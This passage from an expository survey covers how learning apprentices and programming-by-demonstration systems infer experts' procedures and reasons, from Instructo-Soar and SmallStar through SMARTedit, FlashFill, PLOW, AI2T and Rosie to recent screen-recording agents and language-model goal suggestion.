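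A program that cannot explain a step when it is given can wait until the task is finished. For example, the instructor tells the robot to pick up a red block, which it has never done, and begins with "Move to the yellow table." The program cannot explain this step because it does not yet have the later ones or an exact definition of picking something up. It memorizes the steps, guesses the goal from what has changed by the end, and prompts the instructor to correct the guess. It can then explain the steps, and it learns that the table's colour is irrelevant but that the object must be small enough to grip.

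An apprentice can guess the fact missing from an explanation. In one example, the instructor says, "To turn on the light, push the red button," but the program has no stored knowledge that the button affects the light. Because the instruction gives only one action and one purpose, the program guesses that pushing the button turns on the light. It then proposes conditions for this and asks whether they are right. The proposed conditions omit the button's colour, so the instructor has to add it.

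An apprentice could ask the instructor for the missing explanation. Suppose the instructor says, "Never grasp green blocks." The program finds no harm in grasping them, so it asks why. If the instructor answers that green blocks are explosive, the program can complete the explanation using its existing knowledge that touching explosives is dangerous. It will then also avoid blue blocks if it is later told that they are explosive. If the instructor just says "Trust me", the program learns only to avoid green blocks.

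Huffman and Laird removed the program's knowledge that closing the hand around a block means holding it, then taught it to pick one up. The explanation failed, and any of the steps could have been responsible. The program therefore guessed a rule for each step instead of explaining it, using simple relations such as the block being on the table. The rule for moving to the table was too narrow because it covered only blocks, and too broad because it included blocks too large to grip.

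The instructor's wording helps greatly in locating the gap. A phrase such as "to turn on the light" narrows it to the effect of one action, whereas a failed sequence of six steps could have a gap anywhere.

Instructo-Soar was not designed to correct false knowledge, and small errors could build up over a long simulation. These errors usually left the explanation incomplete, but occasionally they let the simulation reach the goal when it should not have. The program could avoid the build-up by explaining one step each time it did the task, starting from the real state of the room, but it then had to carry out a nine-step task nine times to generalize every step.

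The program also asked for help only when it was stuck or had several options. If it had one correct but slow method, it kept using it. When an instructor chose between two methods, the program recorded the preference without explaining why one was better.

### What each response costs

| Response | Cost to the expert | False or poor rules it lets in | Reasons outside the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
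| Reject the example | doing the step by hand again next time | rules that follow from errors in the theory | lost, along with the technique |
| Learn from the leftover part | checking each use of the new rule | rules that are too large or miss a condition | the technique survives without its reason |
| IOU | several examples, including some that do not fit the concept | chance patterns in unexplained features | found only if the examples record the relevant feature |
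| IOE | several examples that vary enough | coincidences shared by all the examples | not found, because it uses only what the explanations mention |
| Trace supporting beliefs | reporting the failure and correcting the belief | any false rule, until it visibly fails | found only if somebody recorded the assumption |
| Ask or guess, as in Instructo-Soar | answering questions and correcting guesses | guesses that the instructor approves carelessly | found if the instructor can state them |

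After a rejection, the expert has to solve the same problem by hand whenever it recurs. A designer who often uses the pass-gate delay, for example, would have to draw it every time. With Hall's method, the program could offer the technique after one example, and the designer would only have to check it. Hall's method therefore seems better for techniques that experts use often, but rejecting a rare one takes less work than checking a list of dubious conjectures.

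Only a teacher can reliably supply a reason that the theory lacks the terms to express. DISCIPLE let its expert point out a missing reason, and Instructo-Soar could learn a new term, such as one object being "stuck to" another, from a sentence describing when it applied. ODYSSEUS could conjecture missing facts by itself, but only of kinds that already appeared in its metarules.

These methods also need a trigger, such as a failed explanation, a bad result or a set of contrasting examples. There may be no such trigger when a program attributes the designer's choice of the NOR circuit to its low transistor count, but the designer chose it for its ready-made layout.

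## Guessing the intended procedure from a demonstration

The apprentices described so far used some theory of their field to search for an expert's reasons. A program that records someone filing documents or tidying a list usually has no such theory. It has information about what each command does to the files or text, but not about the user's goal. In programming by demonstration, the user creates a program by performing a task once or a few times while the computer records the actions and generalizes from them. The main difficulty is that many procedures fit the same recording.

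Suppose a user opens a folder, clicks on the third file and prints it. That file is also the newest and is named "report". Next week the third file, the newest file and the file named "report" may be three different files, and the recorded click doesn't show which one to print. A macro recorder, the simplest tool of this kind, replays the click at the same place on the screen and prints whatever is there.

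Halbert's *SmallStar* explains why graphical interfaces make the problem worse. Someone typing commands can tell the computer to delete every file ending in ".BAS". With a mouse, the same user looks at a list containing A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, selects the first and last files, and deletes them. That selection also fits "files starting with A" and "files starting with A and ending in .BAS". The user did the searching mentally, so the computer has no record of the description they used.

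### Six programs from one edit

A short invented list shows how quickly the possibilities multiply:

1. Ring Ann (home) today
2. Ring Bob and Cy (work) soon
3. Ring Dee (555-0101) Friday

The user wants to delete the remarks in parentheses. Starting at the beginning of line 1, they move the cursor to just before "(home)" and delete those six characters. At least six programs fit the cursor movement, and they make different predictions when the user starts on the second remark:

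| Program for moving the cursor | Where it goes next |
|---|---|
| A. Go to line 1, column 10 | stays where it is |
| B. Move forward nine characters | lands inside "Ring" on line 2 |
| C. Go to just after the next "Ann " | finds nothing |
| D. Go to just before the next "(home)" | finds nothing |
| E. Go to just before the next "(" followed by a letter | just before "(work)" |
| F. Go to just before the next "(" | just before "(work)" |

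When the user moves to "(work)", or corrects a program that went somewhere else, that rules out A to D. E and F still fit everything the user has done, but they differ on line 3, where F stops at Dee's phone number and E skips it.

The deletion is also ambiguous, because the user may have meant "delete six characters" or "delete everything up to the closing parenthesis". The second example doesn't distinguish between these, since "(home)" and "(work)" are the same length. If the program uses F and deletes six characters, line 3 will read "Ring Dee 101) Friday".

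A third example would answer both questions, but users don't want to give many examples. If they have to demonstrate most of the list, they might as well finish it by hand.

### Guesses that the user can check or change

One way to choose is to look for a few kinds of pattern that are common in repetitive work. Cypher's *Eager* describes a program that did this in the background of HyperCard, a Macintosh application for storing information on linked cards. Eager compared each new action with earlier ones. Two actions matched if they used the same command on objects that fitted one of a fixed list of patterns, such as the same item repeated, consecutive numbers or days of the week. It also recognized numbers that were only roughly evenly spaced, because people do not place objects on a screen exactly.

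After finding a match, Eager treated it as the start of a loop's second round and checked whether the following actions matched too. If they did, it put an icon on the screen and highlighted in green what it predicted the user would select next. For example, suppose a user copies the subject lines of messages into a numbered list. After two messages, Eager highlights the subject of the third, and later shows its prediction that the user will type "3." The user can keep working by hand and compare the predictions with their own next steps. Once satisfied, they click the icon and Eager completes the list.

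Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each, without telling them about Eager. They did 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when someone changed method partway through. This is a good result for so simple a method, but the tasks were ones that Eager could handle, and it could not learn a step that depended on a condition. All seven people were uncomfortable when Eager took over. Three clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, without first checking its predictions.

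Green highlighting also shows only the next step, not where the loop will end. A user who expects a program to delete the documents in one folder would be shocked if it went on to delete the rest of the disk. Cypher made Eager stop at the end of the first group it reached, such as the last card in a stack.

Halbert decided against inference. SmallStar, built between 1980 and 1984, was a simplified copy of the Xerox Star office system, and it displayed each recorded program in readable form. It attached a "data description" to every object the user touched, using the object's name by default. If the user had moved a document called "Treaty" out of a folder but meant whichever document came first, they could open the description and change "name" to "position: first". They could also have the program ask for a document each time it ran, or choose "any" and add a loop to move every document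 in the folder.

An earlier version asked users for a description while they were recording, which they found distracting. Defaults let them finish the demonstration first and make corrections later. But users had to notice when a default was wrong, and a program that selects "Treaty" by name works correctly until somebody puts another document in the folder.

The menu also let users specify a file's position in a folder only as first or last, so they could not specify the third. Halbert tried SmallStar informally with five users, who usually succeeded in recording a task, sometimes with a little coaching. The trial suggests that people without programming experience can understand such descriptions, but it doesn't show how often they would correct them in daily work.

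### Keeping every program that fits

Eager and SmallStar each started from a single guess. A more thorough approach keeps all the programs that fit and discards those that later examples rule out. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes a text editor, SMARTedit, that does this. SMARTedit's version spaces held functions that turned one state of the editor (the text, cursor position, clipboard and any selected text) into the next, whereas DISCIPLE's had held rules with conditions that a case either met or failed.

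SMARTedit learned from the states before and after each step and ignored the keystrokes between them. If a user overshot a word and moved back, only the final cursor position counted.

A list of every possible program would be far too long, so SMARTedit built large version spaces out of small ones using an "algebra" of three operations:

- A **union** combines alternatives. A step may be a movement, an insertion or a deletion, and a movement may go to a fixed row and column or search for some text.
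- A **join** puts parts together. A program with two steps is a join of the possibilities for the first step and those for the second.
- A **transform** adapts a general function to a particular use. For example, "add one to a number" can become "go to the next row".

The join saves the most space. If 100 movements and 100 deletions fit the user's actions, they combine into 10,000 programs. SMARTedit can store the two sets separately, as 200 items, provided that whether a movement fits does not depend on which deletion it is paired with.

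Searches for text need even less storage. After the first edit in the call list, the cursor was just before "(home) today". The user may have been looking for "(", "(h", "(ho" or any longer stretch of the text after the cursor. SMARTedit stores only the shortest and longest possibilities. After the second edit, the longest shrinks to "(", the only beginning that "(home) today" and "(work) soon" share. The shortest and longest are now the same, so program F is the only text search left. But SMARTedit can also search for kinds of character, such as punctuation followed by lower-case letters, so a version of program E survives as well.

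SMARTedit predicts the next step by running all the remaining programs and adding up the probabilities of those that give the same result. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a user deleting the comments from a web page. The first comment happened to follow the word "sample". After one demonstration, SMARTedit's best guess, with a probability of 36%, was to move to just after the next "ample". This was wrong, but it scored well because the designers had made five-character search strings the most probable. The user asked for another guess and got the right one, with a probability of 26%. This correction eliminated the programs that searched for "sample" or "ample" and those that used fixed rows and columns. SMARTedit then correctly predicted the move to the third comment, with a probability of 93%.

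In a test on 30 editing tasks, SMARTedit learned 18 from one or two rounds of demonstration and then handled the rest of the file correctly. One of the researchers gave the demonstrations, so a beginner might get worse results. In one of the 18 tasks, the researcher also had to tell SMARTedit when to leave an inner loop.

The slowest task, reformatting an array of numbers, took 19 rounds because two programs gave the same result on every item until the nineteenth, which crossed from one row of the array to the next. If that item had come earlier, three rounds would have been enough. The number of examples a program needs therefore depends heavily on which examples it gets, and a user working from the top of a file has no reason to start with the unusual ones.

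### Ranking the candidates

When users give only one example, the program has to choose among the procedures that fit it. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) presented a method that takes a fraction of a second to find programs for rearranging text and can rank the alternatives. The method became FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013. The user types the result they want for one row, without demonstrating any steps, and FlashFill fills in the others.

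Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, give the example of a user who wants the city from each address in a column. The user types "Cambridge" next to "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". Among more than a million ways of extracting that word are these four:

| Program | 512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911 | 64 128th St,Seattle, WA 98102 |
|---|---|---|
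| Take the third run of letters | Los | Seattle |
| Take the fourth run of letters or digits | Los | Seattle |
| Take the text between the first and second commas | Los Angeles | Seattle |
| Take the text between the first and last commas | Los Angeles | Seattle |

A second example from the Los Angeles row would eliminate the first two programs, but one from the Seattle row would eliminate none, so a user who checked only the Seattle row would think any of the four was correct.

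Simple preferences are not enough to pick the right program. One user turned "Roger" into "Mr. Roger". The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text or a copy of a letter from the name, and such short pieces are usually fixed. But when another user turned "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the equally short "M" had to come from the name. Singh and Gulwani therefore used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each clue, such as the length of a piece or whether it is a capital letter. Using tasks with known correct results, the system adjusted the weights so that some correct program ranked above all the incorrect ones.

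On more than 175 tasks from Excel's developers and from help forums, this ranking cut the average number of examples needed to 1.48, from 4.17 with an earlier ranking that preferred simple programs. One example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

This is probably the most practical of the early methods, and it doesn't need a theory of why the user wants a list of cities. The learned weights reflect what people have usually wanted in similar tasks, which helps most users, but someone with an unusual aim will tend to get the usual program. In the other 26% of tasks, the first program was wrong for some row, and the user had to find that row before giving another example.

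### Evidence beyond the recording

A program can also learn more from a single demonstration by repeating it with changes. *Learning Domain Knowledge for Teaching Procedural Skills* (Angros, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes Diligent, a program that used this method to learn how to operate ship engines in a simulator. Diligent needed to know which steps depended on which, so that an animated tutor could explain each step to students.

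In a simple case, an instructor closes valves 1, 2 and 3. Diligent first guesses that each step makes the next one possible, so valve 1 has to be closed before valve 2, and valve 2 before valve 3. It then experiments:

1. It resets the simulator and repeats the procedure without closing valve 1. Valves 2 and 3 still close.
2. It resets the simulator again and leaves out valve 2. Valve 3 still closes.
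3. It concludes that the order does not matter.

The instructor had to close the valves in some order, and a recording alone could not show whether that order mattered. Diligent determined that it did not, without asking for a second demonstration.

Fifteen computer science graduate students tested the method on two maintenance procedures. Some used demonstrations and experiments, some used demonstrations only, and some entered everything by hand. All of them could edit the result. The table gives the average number of edits they made plus the errors that remained:

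| Method | More complex procedure | Simpler procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and experiments | 20 | 24 |
| Demonstration only | 70 | 32 |
| Entry by hand | 90 | 44 |

The groups had only four to six people, but experiments helped a lot with the complex procedure. On the simpler one, the difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Students who demonstrated the procedure mostly had to delete false dependencies, which Angros and colleagues found easier than noticing missing ones.

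Experiments need a simulator that a program can safely reset, and they reveal only the effects that the simulator includes. Suppose an engineer closes a fuel valve before a repair, in case of a leak, and reopens it afterwards. If the simulator does not model leaks, the repair works without these steps, and Diligent could treat them as unnecessary. Angros and colleagues also chose not to use the method for medical diagnosis, where physicians often take a step to learn about the patient rather than for any effect it has. For example, a program could not learn from a simulator why a physician asked about visual problems.

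The user can supply such reasons by talking. PLOW, which learned tasks in a web browser, had users give a running commentary as they worked. *PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) explains how the program used the wording to interpret what people typed. Suppose a user says, "Let me show you how to find hotels near an address." The word "an" suggests that the address is an input that will change each time. The user then types "hotels" into a search box while saying, "Put hotels here." The spoken and typed words are the same, so PLOW treats "hotels" as a constant. If the user says, "Put the zip code here," the word "the" refers to something already mentioned, and PLOW works out that the zip code is part of the address. Without the commentary, the recording would show both "hotels" and the zip code only as typed text.

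PLOW could also learn a condition that the user mentioned and ask about something they had left out. *Going beyond PBD* (Jung, Allen and colleagues, 2009) describes how it learned loops. The user highlighted a list of hotels and showed PLOW how to extract the name of one. PLOW immediately extracted the other names, so the user could correct any mistakes, and then asked, "When should I stop searching?" It understood answers such as "Get two pages" and "Until the distance is greater than 2 miles". SMARTedit had no way to learn when to stop a loop, and Eager had to guess.

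Outside evaluators tested PLOW in 2006 with 16 people. For types of task that the developers knew about, the evaluators ran the taught procedures with new inputs and scored them 2.82 out of 4 on average. The 16 people then spent a day teaching tasks from a set of ten that the developers had not seen, using any of four systems. They taught 55 procedures, 30 of them with PLOW, and the PLOW procedures received the highest average score, 2.2 out of 4. In a second evaluation in 2007, PLOW scored 3.27.

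People clearly preferred PLOW to the alternatives, one of which learned only by watching. But this is only indirect evidence that commentary helps, because the systems differed in many other ways and people chose which one to use for each task. A score of 2.2 means that many of the procedures were partly wrong. Even with PLOW available, 16 people produced only about three and a half procedures each in a full day.

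### Agents that learn from screen recordings

Computer-using agents have revived programming by demonstration. These agents are AI models that operate ordinary applications by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They can often work out how to do a common task from a written request, but they lack information about a company's internal tools or a particular person's habits.

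*UI-Mate* (2026) describes one way to teach agents by demonstration. A recorder on a Mac saves video along with the user's clicks and typing. For each action, a model that can interpret images compares the screen at that moment with the screen just afterwards and describes what the user did. It groups the steps into named subtasks, and the user can correct the result. Later, the user attaches the saved workflow to a new task, and the agent receives the recorded steps for whichever subtask it has reached. Like SmallStar, the system lets users edit a readable version of the recording, but the descriptions are in ordinary language and are not limited to the options on a menu.

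*Work2Skill* (2026) also combines video with mouse and keyboard events, because screenshots alone can leave it unclear what the user did. It adds the labels that some applications provide for accessibility tools. An agent then writes a reusable "skill", going back to the recording for details as needed. It replaces specific inputs with descriptions of what to use instead, and keeps the rules, the order of dependent steps and the checks for whether the task is finished. PLOW made the same choice between constants and variables from the words "a" and "the", but here the model has to make it from the recording and its general knowledge.

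Because these agents decide what to do at each step, they can make mistakes that a replayed macro would not, but they can also cope with changes that would break a macro, such as a moved button. Testing them on the original task would therefore show little about whether they have learned the intended procedure. *Work2Skill* includes a test in which the requirements change but the application stays the same, and another in which a different model carries out the skill.

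*LegacyWorld* (2026) compares instructions written with experts' help to instructions that a Gemini model generated from one screen recording. The model also received the task's parameters and an example of the expected answer. The recording showed how to attempt the task, but the other material specified what counted as correct, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could learn the whole task from the recording. The researchers warn that shortcuts, typing off screen and experts' unspoken assumptions may be hard to see in a video or missing from it.

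These tests differ too much to be combined into a single figure for how often agents reproduce the intended procedure on changed inputs. A new date in a form is a much smaller change than a new requirement, and an agent given the expected answer format has less to infer than one given only the video.

*ALLOY* (2025) presents a system that turns a demonstration into a workflow diagram, which users can edit and extend to new tasks in their own words. In a user study, it captured people's intent significantly better than written prompts to an agent or workflows that people built by hand. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes agents that search for tutorial videos, convert them into lists of actions and choose the most useful list before each step. They consistently did better than agents with no videos and agents with only written tutorials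 or video transcripts.

The second result suggests that narration is a poor substitute for seeing the actions, but not that it adds little when the actions are also shown. To measure what narration adds, researchers would have to give agents the same demonstrations with and without commentary and test both groups on new inputs. ALLOY's result supports letting people correct and extend a demonstration, as Halbert did, but the comparison does not separate the benefits of demonstrating and editing.

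### Conditions, exceptions and purposes

A better model can choose more sensibly among the procedures that fit a recording, but the recording may not contain all the information needed. In one of Halbert's examples, an office sends parcels by fourth-class mail unless they weigh less than a pound, when it sends them first class. If nobody handles a light parcel during the recording, the program has no evidence of the exception. If one parcel in 20 is light, the chance that ten recorded parcels include none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would take 59 parcels to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

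Even when a light parcel appears, the recording shows only that the user changed "Fourth" to "First". The reason could be the weight, the destination or the customer. In SmallStar, the user added the condition by hand after recording. PLOW could learn it if the user mentioned it, but people leave out conditions that seem obvious to them. A user who forgets about light parcels while demonstrating will probably not mention them either. Each *LegacyWorld* recording follows a "golden path", a run in which everything goes as planned, so the recordings are likely to leave out what an experienced worker does when something goes wrong.

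A learning program can discover an exception by asking about a case that its candidate programs handle differently. In the call list, programs E and F treat line 3 differently, so a learner that compared them could ask, before changing anything, whether to delete Dee's phone number. But if every candidate program sent everything fourth class, comparing them would not have prompted a question about light parcels.

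The user's purpose can matter even more, because it may call for actions that no candidate includes. Suppose the user is deleting the remarks to protect people's privacy, and a fourth line reads "Ring Eve at home, 555-0199". The user would want the number removed, but both E and F leave the line unchanged because it has no parentheses. If the user is only shortening the list to fit on a page, they might need to delete a long remark without parentheses and could keep a short one in parentheses. The edits to the first two lines are the same for either purpose.

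## Apprentices without a hand-written domain theory

Writing a domain theory is not worth the trouble for much everyday work. For example, few people would encode everything that affects where one professor likes to hold meetings. Several later apprentices therefore used little or no domain theory. They still needed a basis for turning a user's action into a rule, and the earliest of them used statistics on the user's past choices.

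### Predicting where a meeting will be

In *Personal learning apprentices*, Mitchell (1991) argued that many personalized assistants were impractical because their knowledge bases cost too much to build and maintain. Mitchell had helped develop LEAP, but this paper presented the Calendar Apprentice (CAP), which learned without proofs. From June 1991, a secretary used CAP to manage a faculty member's meetings, and this ordinary work supplied the training data.

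CAP predicted a meeting's location, duration, start time and day of the week from facts about the people attending and from past meetings. Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994), in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, describe a version that learned with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case that ends in a prediction. Suppose a calendar contains ten past meetings:

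| People attending | In the office | In the seminar room |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 4 | 0 |
| One visitor | 0 | 1 |
| Several students | 0 | 3 |
| Several visitors | 0 | 2 |

The learner first tests the attribute that best separates the two locations. Splitting the ten meetings by whether one person or several are coming, and predicting the more common location in each group, gets one meeting wrong. Splitting them by whether the attendees are students or visitors gets three wrong, so the learner tests the number of people first. (Real programs use a finer measure than counting mistakes, but it leads to the same choice here.) For meetings with one person, the learner then tests whether that person is a student. The finished tree predicts the office for a student coming alone and the seminar room for all other meetings.

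This method uses past cases instead of an explanation. Four meetings support the prediction for a single student, but only one supports the prediction for a single visitor, and that meeting may have been in the seminar room only because somebody was painting the office.

In early tests on two features of meetings, Mitchell found that CAP's learned rules performed about as well as rules written by hand. This was encouraging because the learned rules required no extra work from the user, but the tests were preliminary and CAP had only one regular user. On 1,685 records from Mitchell's own calendar, CAP predicted a meeting's location correctly 64% of the time. A different statistical method, which adjusted the weights of many small patterns after its mistakes, later reached 75% on the same records, so at least some of CAP's errors came from its learning method and not from unpredictable habits.

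Changing habits are a problem for any program of this kind. Suppose a professor has met individual students in the office 100 times and then starts meeting them in a café. A learner that gives every past meeting equal weight will keep predicting the office until there have been more than 100 café meetings. A learner that uses only the latest 20 meetings will switch after 11, but it will have very few examples of rarer kinds of meeting.

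A program that had the reason for a habit could update its predictions as soon as that reason no longer applied. If the professor chose the office for its whiteboard, and somebody moves the whiteboard to the seminar room, a program with this information could predict the new location before the first meeting there. CAP's records could show that meetings with a single student took place in the office, but not whether this was because of the whiteboard, the professor's preference or the secretary's convenience.

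### Explaining one step of arithmetic

Another group of apprentices does explain each action, but with a small library of general operations instead of a theory of the field. Researchers built them largely to create intelligent tutoring systems, which check a student's work step by step. Such a tutor needs rules for every correct next step, and programming the tutor can take 200 to 300 hours for each hour of teaching. With an apprentice, the person creating the tutor solves a few problems and grades the program's attempts at others. The tutor then uses the rules the apprentice has learned.

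SimStudent (2007) and the Apprentice Learner (2016) both work without a hand-written domain theory. To explain a demonstrated step, each program searches for a combination of operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that produces the same result. *Apprentice Tutor Builder* (2024) compares these operations to "mental steps". In a simple case from *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning* (2024), the Apprentice Learner explains an answer as adding the first and second numbers and copying the result into the answer field.

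Often several combinations fit. Suppose an author is teaching a program to add 2/3 and 1/2, and types 6 as the new denominator.

1. The program reads the four numbers on the screen, which are 2, 3, 1 and 2.
2. It tries adding and multiplying each pair. There are six pairs, so this gives 12 formulas.
3. It keeps the formulas that produce 6. There are two, because 6 is the product of the two denominators and also the product of the first fraction's numerator and denominator.
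4. If it also tries formulas with two operations, it finds more, such as adding both denominators and the second numerator.

Another problem separates them:

| Explanation of the 6 | 2/3 + 1/2 | 4/5 + 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two denominators | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Multiply the first numerator by the first denominator | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Add both denominators and the second numerator | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 |

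*AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes a successor to these programs that lets the author show immediately which explanation of a step is right. AI2T sometimes finds thousands of explanations for a step. The author can pick one from a drop-down list, click on the numbers they used, or describe the formula in words. AI2T also highlights the boxes that each formula uses. This would help with 2/3 + 1/2, where the 2 in "3 × 2" could be the numerator of 2/3 or the denominator of 1/2.

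Like DISCIPLE, AI2T asks its teacher to confirm an explanation, but AI2T's explanation contains much less. It shows how to calculate the 6 but not why the calculation is right. The calculation is right because multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value, and a library of addition and multiplication operations does not include that fact.

The program therefore cannot detect a teacher's mistake. Suppose the teacher adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, which gives 2/5. The program can explain both numbers, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 3 = 5, so it would learn the wrong method as readily as the correct one. LEAP's proof step would catch an equivalent error in a circuit.

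This weakness is useful for studying how people learn. SIERRA, a program Kurt VanLehn described in 1990, learned arithmetic from examples in a similar way. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025) reports that SIERRA reproduced and explained more of the mistakes in records of subtraction problems than earlier case-by-case analyses had.

### Learning when a formula applies

A rule includes a formula, where to find its inputs, and when to use it. *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (2026) separates the learning of these three parts and concentrates on finding the formula. The last part matters because multiplying the denominators is the right first step for 2/3 + 1/2, for example, but 2/7 + 3/7 needs no conversion.

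Learning the formula and the location of its inputs usually takes only one or two examples. Learning the conditions takes longer. AI2T learns them by proposing steps on a new problem and having the author mark each one right or wrong. *Teaching the Teacher* reports that SimStudent learned more accurate rules from this kind of tutoring than from demonstrations alone, because it received negative feedback on steps it had applied incorrectly.

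AI2T keeps a set of conditions that fit the grades so far, much like a version space. If these conditions give conflicting results for a proposed step, it shows a low certainty score. It also learns the order of steps from the author's solutions. It treats the order as fixed until the author does the same steps in a different order, and then relaxes it.

Weitekamp and colleagues measured the completeness of the learned rules, which is the share of situations in 100 new problems where the rules allow every correct next step and no incorrect one. They ran two studies with ten people each, mostly graduate students. The version in the first study could not learn the order of steps separately, had a less developed interface, and used an easier form of column addition.

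| | Column addition | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| First study: people who reached 100% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 8 |
| Second study: people who reached 100% | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Second study: median | 100% | 99% |
| Second study: lowest score | 89% | 39% |

In the second study, the median training time per subject was 22 minutes. An earlier study of column addition with the Apprentice Learner had a median completeness of 92% and a median time of 41 minutes, and nobody reached 100%. The improvement is large, but the researchers changed both the learning method and the interface, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

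The median for fractions also does not reflect two very poor results, 39% and 40%. The same two people had fallen short on addition, and both had made mistakes during training. All ten participants stopped when they believed their program was correct and complete, but half of them were wrong about fractions. The certainty scores may help people judge when to stop. Of the four who used them for this, three reached 100% in both subjects, but the group is too small to establish much.

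A simulation shows that choosing the right explanation is not enough. Weitekamp and colleagues replaced the human author with a program that always supplied the correct formula and graded every step correctly. They ran each version of the learner 40 times on 100 addition problems. The full version learned complete rules in all 40 runs. The learner did so in 19 runs without the part that learned the order of steps, and in 10 runs with an ordinary decision tree, the kind of method CAP used. Complete rules for column addition are hard to learn because a step such as carrying a 1 is right in some columns and wrong in others.

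These results provide little evidence about private intentions. The researchers told participants which procedure to teach and pointed out when they strayed from it. This made sense for arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the target, but there is no agreed standard for checking a designer's preferences or a professor's habits.

### A robot that asks for the goal

Other apprentices learn the expert's purpose by asking. In interactive task learning, a person teaches a program a new task through ordinary means such as conversation and demonstration. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan and Laird, 2014) describes Rosie, a robot arm that moved foam blocks around a table-top model of a kitchen. Rosie used explanation-based learning, but its theory covered only the effects of actions. The theory started with hand-written models of basic actions,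 such as opening the pantry or putting down an object, and each task Rosie learned was added to it for use in learning larger tasks.

In one session, the instructor tells Rosie to store the red cylinder, which it has never done.

1. Rosie asks for the goal. The instructor answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed.
2. Rosie can search for a sequence of actions that reaches this goal. If it finds none within its search limit, it asks what to do next. The instructor tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry.
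3. When the task is finished, Rosie recalls the starting situation and simulates the instructed steps, checking how they lead to the goal.
4. It keeps only the facts that the simulation needed. One resulting rule is that, when storing an object, if the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open, Rosie should close it.

Instructo-Soar generalized only one step each time it did a task, but Rosie can generalize all the steps after one execution because it explains the whole sequence from memory.

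The simulation cannot determine which objects the instructor meant as examples, so Rosie relies on the wording of the command. It generalizes the red cylinder to any object because the command mentions it, and keeps the pantry fixed because the command doesn't mention it. Mohan and Laird point out that this fails if "store the eggs" and "store the rice" refer to different places. Rosie was told where the object should go but not why, so it has no basis for sending eggs to the fridge.

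With a search limit of four actions, Rosie found every step of the storing task, so the instructor only had to give it the goal. A program that can predict the effects of its actions can often work out how to reach a goal, but a person still has to specify that goal. Mohan and Laird also assumed that the instructor made no mistakes. If the instructor gave the wrong goal, Rosie's explanation would still correctly show how to reach that goal.

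### Letting a language model propose the goal

Stating a goal for every object in a kitchen is tedious, and many of the goals are common knowledge. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) therefore had a language model suggest the goals. Their simulated robot had to tidy an office kitchen by moving 30 objects to the right places and closing five doors or drawers.

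For each kind of object, the robot sent GPT-3 the name of the task, its location and a description of the object, along with worked examples of similar tasks. It then asked a person about GPT-3's suggestions one at a time. For a glass in the dish rack, the person rejected the first suggestion, the dishwasher, and accepted the second, the cupboard. If the person rejected three suggestions, the robot asked them to state the goal.

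The main conditions came out as follows. An experimenter played the part of the instructor.

| Source of the goals | Source of the steps | Goals achieved | Instructions given | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 76 | 757 |
| Person | Search | 100% | 40 | 603 |
| GPT-3, unchecked | Search | 54% | 14 | 76 |
| GPT-3, checked by a person | Search | 100% | 70 | 360 |

Adding GPT-3 to search and instruction cut the person's words from 603 to 360, but raised the number of instructions from 40 to 70. Of these, 43 were yes-or-no answers, and only 13 were yes, so the person rejected more than two-thirds of the suggestions. GPT-3 still saved the person effort, since saying no is easier than describing a goal, but effort fell by less than the word count did.

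GPT-3 was much better at suggesting steps. In conditions where it proposed actions, its first suggestion was right 96% of the time. Its mistakes about goals came largely from missing local information. When nobody checked its answers, it had the robot put empty bottles and cans in the fridge because it had no information that they were empty, try to close bins that had no lids, and put some pantry items in the cupboard.

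Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, and one with access to a camera could probably tell that a bottle was empty. But it still could not deduce from general knowledge whether this office keeps its crackers in the cupboard or the pantry, so it would have to be told or observe this itself.

### Reasons that sound right

A language model can also suggest why an expert took a step. Agents taught by screen recording already use such models to describe what a user did, and asking the models for the purpose too is a small addition. If an expert chose the circuit of three NOR gates, a model could suggest that the expert had a ready-made layout or chose it out of habit, as readily as that it uses few transistors. It could suggest reasons in nearly any field without anyone writing a domain theory first.

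However, the model's reason comes without a proof. For some questions, a separate program can check the model's answer. A verifier can check that a proposed circuit computes the right function, as LEAP did, and Rosie's simulation can check whether proposed steps reach a goal. But neither can check a claim about what the designer was thinking. Like FlashFill's ranking, the model will tend to favour the most common reason, which may not be this designer's.

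An apprentice that uses a language model this way also loses the failed explanations that ODYSSEUS learned from, because the model can produce a reason for almost any action, including a mistake. For example, if a designer accidentally left two inverters in a row, which do not change the circuit's function, the model might produce the explanation that they were there to strengthen the signal. If the apprentice accepted this, it would store the mistake as a technique.

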